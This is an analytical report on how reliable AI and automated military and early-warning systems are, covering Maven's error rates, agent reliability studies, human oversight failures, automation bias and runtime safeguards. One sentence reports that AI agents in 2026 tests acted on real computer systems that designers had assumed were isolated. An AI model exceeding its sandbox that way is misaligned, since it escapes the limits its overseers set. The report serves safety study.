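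In *Project Maven* (2024), the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated figures that Bloomberg had published early that year on how often soldiers and Maven correctly identify tanks. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that did most to develop Maven for targeting, were right 84 per cent of the time. Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and this could drop to 30 per cent on a snowy day. The soldiers presumably do worse in snow too, but the quoted figures do not include their result for snow.

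In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when the war in Ukraine began in February 2022, the software had not been adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Maven's developers gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and retrained the algorithms overnight. By May, according to Kraus, the corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, adds that the algorithms had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

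Two other figures come only from *The world this wiki*, a private collection of notes, and deserve less weight. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan reportedly succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked against jungle instead of dust. Maven reportedly still produced about ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Analysts searching 100 square kilometres would therefore have about a thousand to dismiss.

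All this looks like distribution shift, but it also shows that learned systems can be easier to correct. When the radar in DARPA's example lost its four aircraft, engineers needed several days to write and deliver a correction. Maven's developers could start improving their algorithms overnight, without working out exactly what about the snow had caused the errors. DARPA had hoped that expert systems would allow such quick repairs, and learned systems have come closer to doing so. But Maven's developers needed pictures of the real war to train on, which they could get only once it had begun, and a missile defence would have no such data until the missiles were in the air.

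Most of the later evidence comes from the sea. Maven's developers collected a huge amount of data on Chinese warships and trained algorithms to guide drones to them. Manson says in the interview with Bateman that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic target recognition on the drones had not been successful. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she says that spray on the lens of a small boat's camera could make the algorithm lose track of a ship. She also blames delays, bureaucratic rivalry and manufacturers who preferred their own software, so weak algorithms were only part of the problem.

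CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that software developed from Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. It also writes that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. The algorithms have probably improved a good deal since 2024, but we cannot tell from the public figures by how much, or whether they now work in snow.

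### What general-purpose models change

Each of Maven's algorithms learned from a limited set of labelled pictures of particular things. Since about 2020, developers have instead trained very large models on much of the text and many of the pictures on the internet. This approach is more promising for handling unanticipated situations, because so much data may include conditions that nobody thought of.

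An early demonstration was OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. On ImageNet it scored 76.2 per cent, the same as an older kind of classifier trained on ImageNet itself. On ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, the older classifier scored 32.6 per cent and CLIP 72.3. Nobody had listed the possible angles and settings, but CLIP's broader training data seems to have covered enough of them.

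Language models have made similar progress with common sense. Chanda and Banerjee quote a 2020 exchange in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that a foot has two eyes and a blade of grass has one. They thought a collection of obvious facts, perhaps drawn from children's schoolbooks, might fix this. Later models largely stopped making such mistakes without the help of such a collection. A current model can also give sensible advice about a fallen tree, a road accident or a flat tyre on the way to a friend's house.

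Such a model would probably list the moon if asked what might confuse a long-range radar. The ability to generate a thousand possible hazards quickly is a real benefit to designers. But listing the moon is poor evidence of foresight, because the false alarm of 1960 is famous and the model's training data very likely included accounts of it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because its designers tried to make the tasks unlike anything in the training data. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

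The improvement by the autumn showed that the March score did not mark a permanent limit. It is also strong evidence against any claim that machines can respond sensibly only to situations that somebody has described to them in advance.

It is less clear how far this carries over to war or nuclear warning. A player in these games can experiment with moves, and a wrong one does little harm. A missile defence cannot fire a few interceptors to learn the rules. The games also have no opponent who studies the player between rounds, as Wang and Gleave's program in effect studied KataGo. And 62.7 per cent is still well below what people achieve.

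The Foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9 per cent. The lower score came from its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back, which it used so that it could compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. Optimists can reasonably argue that the higher score shows what the model can do when people use it properly. The 37-point gap, with the same model playing the same games, also shows that a test result depends on the whole system and its setting, not just the model.

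### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A commander needs a system that will do a task nearly every time, not one that can only do it sometimes. To measure this difference, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time and the length it completes 80 per cent of the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were about 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, less than a tenth as long.

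METR fits a curve to its results in which the odds of success change by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. The odds are one to one at 289 minutes and four to one at 27 minutes, so they improve by about half each time the task length is halved. For success 99 times in 100, the length would have to be halved more than 11 times from 289 minutes, to about seven seconds. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because METR's tasks are not designed to measure such high success rates and the curve may have quite a different shape there. But it illustrates that a 50 per cent result is a poor guide to the reliability that weapons need.

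The lengths of task that systems can complete at 50 and 80 per cent success have both grown quickly. METR estimated in 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In May the UK's AI Security Institute calculated that the length at 80 per cent success was doubling roughly every four months. Systems therefore do become more reliable at a given task, some time after they first succeed at it.

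Rabanser and colleagues studied repeated attempts more directly, running every task five times. They used 165 questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks, leaving out another 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers wherever the companies allowed it.

One of their measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 per cent of all attempts. The first always solves 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 60 per cent chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. The first is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

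Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers introduced technical faults, such as timeouts and errors, into a fifth of all tool calls, and the agents recovered well from them. Recent models also broke fewer of the rules they had been given. But overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and how well the agents predicted their own success, had improved only slightly over two years of new releases, and barely at all on GAIA.

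Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. An agent that fails every time is therefore perfectly consistent. But an agent that improves from 50 to 90 per cent on every task has become far more reliable in the ordinary sense of doing what is needed. Accuracy rose steadily in their tests, so reliability as engineers define it rose too, but people's ability to predict when an agent would fail hardly improved.

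For a weapon, that may matter more than the average. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that always answers 70 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its answers don't help anyone decide which results to check. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. In the customer-service tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their success rate even modestly by skipping the tasks they were least sure of.

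The study covers only two sets of tasks, uses only one way of connecting the models to each, and excludes hostile attacks. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. Its tests are small by the standards of reliability engineering. Even if an agent had succeeded on all 130 attempts at the customer-service tasks, and the attempts had been independent, testers could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate was below about 2.3 per cent.

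More attempts would not entirely solve this. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers can calculate a failure rate only if they know what counts as a failure, what inputs the system will receive and what conditions it will run under. An agent on the open web may meet any page, tool or instruction, so nobody can write its operational profile. During tests in 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems, although the test designers had assumed that the agents were isolated.

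*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises banks and similar firms to set a minimum result for each measure before testing begins and not to combine the measures into one score. Rabanser and colleagues likewise kept safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

### Which predictions of the 1980s held up

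The critics of Strategic Computing were right about expert systems, which never acquired common sense from rules that people wrote. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described the AI of their day as having less common sense than a small child, and cited machine translation as a promise that researchers had failed to keep. Neither criticism fairly applies to the leading models of 2026, so the critics were wrong if they meant that no machine could acquire common sense.

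DARPA made a different mistake when it wrote in 1983 that the methods for mechanising common sense had solidified. The methods that eventually worked were decades away and quite unlike the ones it was funding. The Defense Science Board's task force has the best record on this point. In 1984 it worried that collecting rules by hand would cost too much, and recommended research on programs that would acquire knowledge by reading.

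Parnas's doubts about AI have held up only in part. He was doubtful about automatic programming, yet CSIS notes that many technology companies now say AI agents do most of their software development under the supervision of human engineers. Automatic programming still needs a trustworthy specification, however, which was the reason for his doubt. He also objected that an expert system needs an expert to copy, and that no human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in space. A learned system does not need an expert, but it needs correctly labelled examples, and there are none for decoys that an enemy has kept secret until the day of the attack.

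His complaint that builders could not say when such systems would fail has held up best. Engineers could at least read the rules of an expert system. A modern model contains billions of numbers, and researchers can explain some of what it does, but they cannot yet examine those numbers and list the situations in which it will fail.

Critics' broadest claim in the 1980s was that any computer system responds appropriately only in a limited range of situations. That range is far wider now, and for a general-purpose model it includes many situations its designers never considered. The claim still holds, since every system tested so far fails in some situations. But it has become less informative, because people also fail in some situations, and the critics were relying on people to catch the machine's mistakes.

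## Can human operators catch what the machine misses?

People kept the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 from escalating, so the critics of the 1980s wanted people to stay in control of such systems. But Smith noticed that this gives designers a dilemma, because engineers can prove very little about how a person will behave. They can be more confident about what a system will do if they leave people out, but then nobody can stop it when it encounters something like the moonrise. A person who is able to intervene may correct the system's mistake or make a new one.

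Smith's example of a new mistake was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where the design gave the operators a large role. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel showed only that an electrical signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much cooling water when it had too little, and they cut back the emergency supply.

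A common way around the dilemma is to specify what the system will do if its operators act in a certain way. Smith thought this led designers to prove the wrong thing. They could show that the voltage on a line would rise by three volts when someone pressed a key, but not that the system would launch a missile only if an attack was real.

Smith also pointed out that nobody calls a person "correct". A soldier has to interpret orders, and a court martial can punish one who obeys an order to murder civilians. People want soldiers to be reliable, by which Smith meant experienced, responsible and capable of good judgement, rather than having a low failure rate. Even a person who is reliable in this sense will sometimes do the wrong thing.

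### Launch-on-warning

Like the critics of Strategic Computing, Borning credited human judgement and enough time with stopping the alarms of 1979 and 1980. He added that NORAD's procedures called for a second kind of sensor to confirm any attack. Satellites could detect a missile's burning engine almost at once, and radars could later detect the missile in flight. The two were very unlikely to give false alarms at the same moment in peacetime.

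Launch-on-warning would remove much of this protection. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It appealed to planners because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. But waiting for the radars to confirm an attack could use up about 15 minutes of a 30-minute flight.

The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited version that relied only on satellites. About 50 missiles would take off unarmed, and a second command would arm them in flight. Garwin calculated the risk that electrical noise would imitate the launch code. He found that even if a thousand random codes arrived every minute, accidental launches would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading" because it left out everything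 else that could go wrong. For example, Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming and might fire back.

Borning expected any government that adopted the policy to switch it on only in a crisis, when officers would be least willing to dismiss a warning. He described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Each report must have made the others easier to believe, but the jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

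Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress that American forces were already "operationally geared for launch on warning". He proposed that the United States instead wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. Borning thought this would make a crisis much more stable, if the command system could survive that long.

### How much depended on Petrov?

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a satellite warning centre near Moscow. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. According to the usual explanation, the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, in an alignment its designers had not allowed for. The false alarm was very similar to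 the one at Thule.

Petrov had a few minutes to decide, and he reported a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, which he knew well as an engineer. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had a "funny feeling" in his gut, and he put his odds of being right at no better than even.

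Petrov's job was to report to his superiors. Some retellings say he refused to launch missiles, but he had none to launch. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, since a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. The Russian government had an interest in saying so, but independent specialists such as Pavel Podvig also doubt that Soviet leaders would have acted on the satellites alone. Much of the story depends on what Petrov and a former superior remembered years later. He probably spared some anxious leaders about fifteen minutes of dangerous alarm, which mattered a good deal only weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

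Petrov's success is also weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right throughout the Cold War, because no real attack came. Petrov's rule that a real attack would involve many missiles was sensible, but it would have led him to dismiss a small attack.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating a process can make the problems with its human operators worse. She observed that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. The operator mostly watches a working machine and has to take over when it fails.

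People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, yet an operator who has hardly touched the controls for months must take over when the plant is most difficult to handle. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that someone without the skill to run the process could not supervise it either, because they would not know what to look for.

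Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Simulators help, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses. *The ironies of automation*, a later review of published cases, found that the ironies she had described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. The cases alone could not show how widespread these ironies were.

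Military crews have made two opposite mistakes when supervising machines. One is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, or do nothing because the machine has given no alarm. The other is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

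On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls the ship's weapons, recorded that the airliner was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed as it approached. According to the Navy's investigation, he had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

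The crew of the Vincennes knew that Iran had F-14s at the airport the aircraft had taken off from. They had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there. One sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. Someone called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged this. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, had decided that it was no threat. But the Vincennes crew also knew that a year earlier the captain of another frigate, the Stark, had not fired on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and that two missiles had killed 37 of his crew.

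*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. That goes somewhat further than the official investigation. Aegis recorded the right speed and altitude, but the crew were responsible for identifying the aircraft, and the misleading military identification code had also come from the ship's equipment. The crew misread correct data, and the design of the displays made this easier to do. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read a series of numbers on a smaller display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, recommended work on the displays.

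Patriot crews trusted their computers too much in the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a combination of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

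The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that they had no data link to their headquarters, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

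In the second case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without any further human decision.

The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It also noted that there had been roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose the computer identifies every real missile and misidentifies only one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. For every 4,000 friendly flights, it will report five missiles, four of which will be friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the computer is right 99.9 per cent of the time might reasonably believe every report, even though most would be false.

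### Four seconds to respond

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on people to correct a machine. Its software could move the tail to push the nose down, based on data from a single sensor. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if the software did this by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. Smith had warned about this kind of specification, in which the system is safe provided its operators do their part.

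When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The software then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots did not know the software existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to his first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

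People could catch the error, but not reliably. The evening before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moved the tail, then flew on and landed safely. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could think about the problem while the other two flew.

The pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 had instructions issued after the first crash. They switched off the motor as instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

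American accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to the unwanted movement, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing could have learned from this that the four-second response it assumed was too optimistic.

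### The Gettysburg shoots down its own side's jet

Aegis had improved a great deal by December 2024. *TWZ's F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the version on the cruiser USS Gettysburg as one of the most modern in service, with far better sensors than the Vincennes had. The Gettysburg was in the Red Sea to protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. On the night of 21–22 December, its crew mistook two of the carrier's own F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

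The ship's screens labelled the jets "unknown". According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors on duty had just started their shift and did not know that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, so an aircraft without a friendly label must have looked much more suspicious to them than it was. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the data link to other ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. The crew had also reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an aircraft overhead was having problems.

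The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says no mechanical failures contributed, but it also reports the identification fault. Navy officials told reporters that this fault was not limited to cruisers and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

The investigators still put much of the blame on people. They found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly to stop someone else's mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025)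 also blames a lack of joint training.

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Its crew had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes and did not properly understand when or how the jets would return. *Air Force Times*' "Five minutes of chaos" (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle for the whole group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

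### What experiments have measured

Accident reports cannot show how common these mistakes are, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew gets it right. Experiments give a better idea. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some of them had a computer that announced important events but occasionally missed one. Those students failed to respond to 41 per cent of the events the computer missed, compared with only 3 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were always right.

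Professionals can make the same mistake. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier and colleagues gave experienced airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments showed nothing wrong, but every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

Better machines may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and its operator catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, so 10 mistakes get through in every 10,000 cases. If engineers cut the machine's error rate to one in 1,000, but the operator now catches only three mistakes out of ten, seven get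 through, a reduction of only 30%. If the operator also wrongly overrules the better machine in one case out of 500, the two together make more mistakes than the machine would alone.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how knowledge of AI affects people's trust in it during a military task. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

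In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and found that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging because there were good reasons to expect the opposite, such as the pressure on officers to decide quickly. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. The experiment was also a 12-minute survey taken for a little course credit, so it did not test how cadets perform under fire or after hours of watching a quiet screen.

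The most careful experiments with language models as advisers come from medicine. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently did not use it well.

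In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from ChatGPT would mislead 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received advice that the researchers had made wrong in three cases out of six. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who received correct advice throughout, so the course did not fully protect them.

Doctors ignored good advice in one trial and accepted bad advice in the other, which suggests that they had trouble telling good advice from bad. Language models make this harder because their mistakes tend to be plausible. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if Lyell and Coiera are right, people may catch a smaller share of them.

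### When people succeed

Some people in these cases had only minutes or seconds to respond, but time alone does not distinguish the successes from the failures.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence that could have exposed the mistake | Was it safe to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Minutes | The sensors had detected no attack | Yes, briefly |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | The reported attack was implausibly small | Yes, briefly |
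| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The aircraft was climbing | The crew thought not |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | The aircraft's path was about to change | The crew thought not |
| Lion Air, 2018 | 11 minutes in all, but seconds for each response | The two pilots' instruments disagreed | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Enough, according to investigators | Several signs that the jets were friendly | The crew thought not |

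The last column fits the outcomes best. Petrov and the NORAD officers would lose little by waiting a few minutes. The crews of the Vincennes, the Patriot battery and the Gettysburg believed they would die if they waited and the threat was real. Launch-on-warning would put nuclear commanders in the same position as those crews, since the commanders would expect to lose their missiles if they waited. This supports Borning's objection to the policy even if Petrov's part in 1983 was modest.

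People also need time to look at each case. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people to match a unit of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people worked around the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend about 29 person-minutes on each target, while 2,000 people could spend 48 person-hours. The larger group would spend much of that time finding and copying information that Maven now supplies automatically, but they would spend some of it noticing that something was wrong.

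Evidence helps operators most when it comes from a separate source and is easy to see. At NORAD, officers could telephone another command post and check the sensors directly. On the Gettysburg, several sources of information had failed together, and the crew did not know it. An AI adviser that uses the same radar data as the warning system would not provide an independent check, even if its advice sounded sensible.

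Operators also need practice that includes the machine's mistakes. The Patriot crews had trained to fire quickly at real threats, and such training may make a crew worse at recognising false alarms. Petrov knew his system well enough to doubt it, although he had never seen a real attack.

Finally, someone must have the authority to refuse and know how to use it. Lion Air's pilots had full authority over their aircraft, but nobody had told them about the software they were trying to counteract. On the Gettysburg and in the rest of the carrier's group, many people were in a position to object or order a ceasefire, but investigators found that they had not practised together enough to do so in time.

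## Can restrictions on use keep a system within its limits?

Designers cannot foresee every condition, and operators miss some of a machine's mistakes, so a more modest approach is to use a system only where people have good reason to trust it. Engineers can specify where it may operate, add a simple controller that takes over when it leaves safe limits, or have it detect inputs unlike its training data. They then need to identify safe conditions, which is easier than predicting everything that could go wrong.

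### Setting boundaries in advance

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive, which can include cities, types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A car that is about to leave its domain should stop somewhere safe or hand over to a person. Waymo recorded its low crash rate with cars that it kept within such boundaries, so the method can work.

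But the list can include only the kinds of conditions that somebody has thought of. A list for the Thule radar might have covered cold, snow and meteors, and the radar would still have been within its listed limits when the moon rose. Conditions that are harmless separately may also cause trouble together, and twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations.

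On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it says they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo had apparently not planned for dark signals across a large part of a city, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

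Somebody also has to enforce restrictions on use. The Patriot's designers expected crews to move their batteries every few hours, but nothing in the machine made them do so. A program that forced a restart every eight hours would have kept the clock error small even if nobody had known about it, though each restart would have meant up to 90 seconds without protection.

Limits on area and time are useful for the same reason, and the commander who sets them does not need to know what might fool the system. Suppose that something that can fool a drone occurs on average once in every 500 square kilometres. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering it, and one that searches 1,000 has about an 86 per cent chance.

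### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arrangement called Simplex. A complex controller runs the system and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A second controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A monitor repeatedly checks the system's state and, if necessary, switches to the simple controller while there is still time to recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight-control program and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

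For example, a complex program might drive a car at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, with a backup that can only brake. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, plus another 10 if braking starts half a second late. A monitor must therefore switch control to the backup at least 50 metres from the obstacle. This works whatever the reason the complex program failed to brake, so it protects against mistakes that nobody predicted, including those of a learned system.

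On ice, though, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 210 metres to stop. Like the complex program, the monitor relies on a model made by designers. The monitor's model is much smaller and easier to check, but the designers can still fail to account for ice.

The best-known success of this kind is a program that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014 to guard against human mistakes. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the program rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. It cannot protect pilots from obstacles missing from the map.

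A safeguard can also cause an accident. The software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX was meant to keep the aircraft from pitching up too far. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, its standard safety manoeuvre, dragging her about six metres. Stopping or pulling over is usually safe, but the car's designers had evidently not considered that a person might be underneath it.

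### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A learned system may encounter something unfamiliar while its speed, position and every other measured quantity are normal. Developers therefore try to make it detect inputs unlike its training data, so that it can request help instead of guessing. A detector usually scores each input for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that an image classifier's confidence could serve as a rough score, because it tends to be lower on unfamiliar images. Later methods also use values computed inside the model.

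Detectors of unfamiliar inputs work better when those inputs differ more from familiar ones. The expanded 2023 version of the OpenOOD benchmark includes detectors for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the better detectors score the unfamiliar one higher about 95 per cent of the time when the two kinds are very different and roughly 80 per cent of the time when the new objects resemble familiar ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

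Some failures are hard to predict. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested models that estimate how likely an image is. The models had learned from small photographs of animals and vehicles, but they assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs gives mostly false alarms when those inputs are rare. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures a day and ten of them show something new. If the detector flags 95 per cent of those ten and 5 per cent of the ordinary pictures, the drone's operator will receive about 509 alarms a day. Only nine or ten of those alarms will be correct, so most people would soon stop checking them.

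Detectors also have limits that better engineering cannot remove. A detector either accepts or rejects every possible input, and it has to accept most familiar inputs to be useful. If a new situation produces only inputs that the detector accepts, the detector will miss it. In 2021 Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will occur.

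Familiar and unfamiliar inputs may also overlap. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources of data by their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. For any detector:

False alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

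If the distance is 0.6, the two rates must add up to at least 40 per cent. A detector that flags only 5 per cent of familiar inputs will miss at least 35 per cent of unfamiliar ones, however it is designed.

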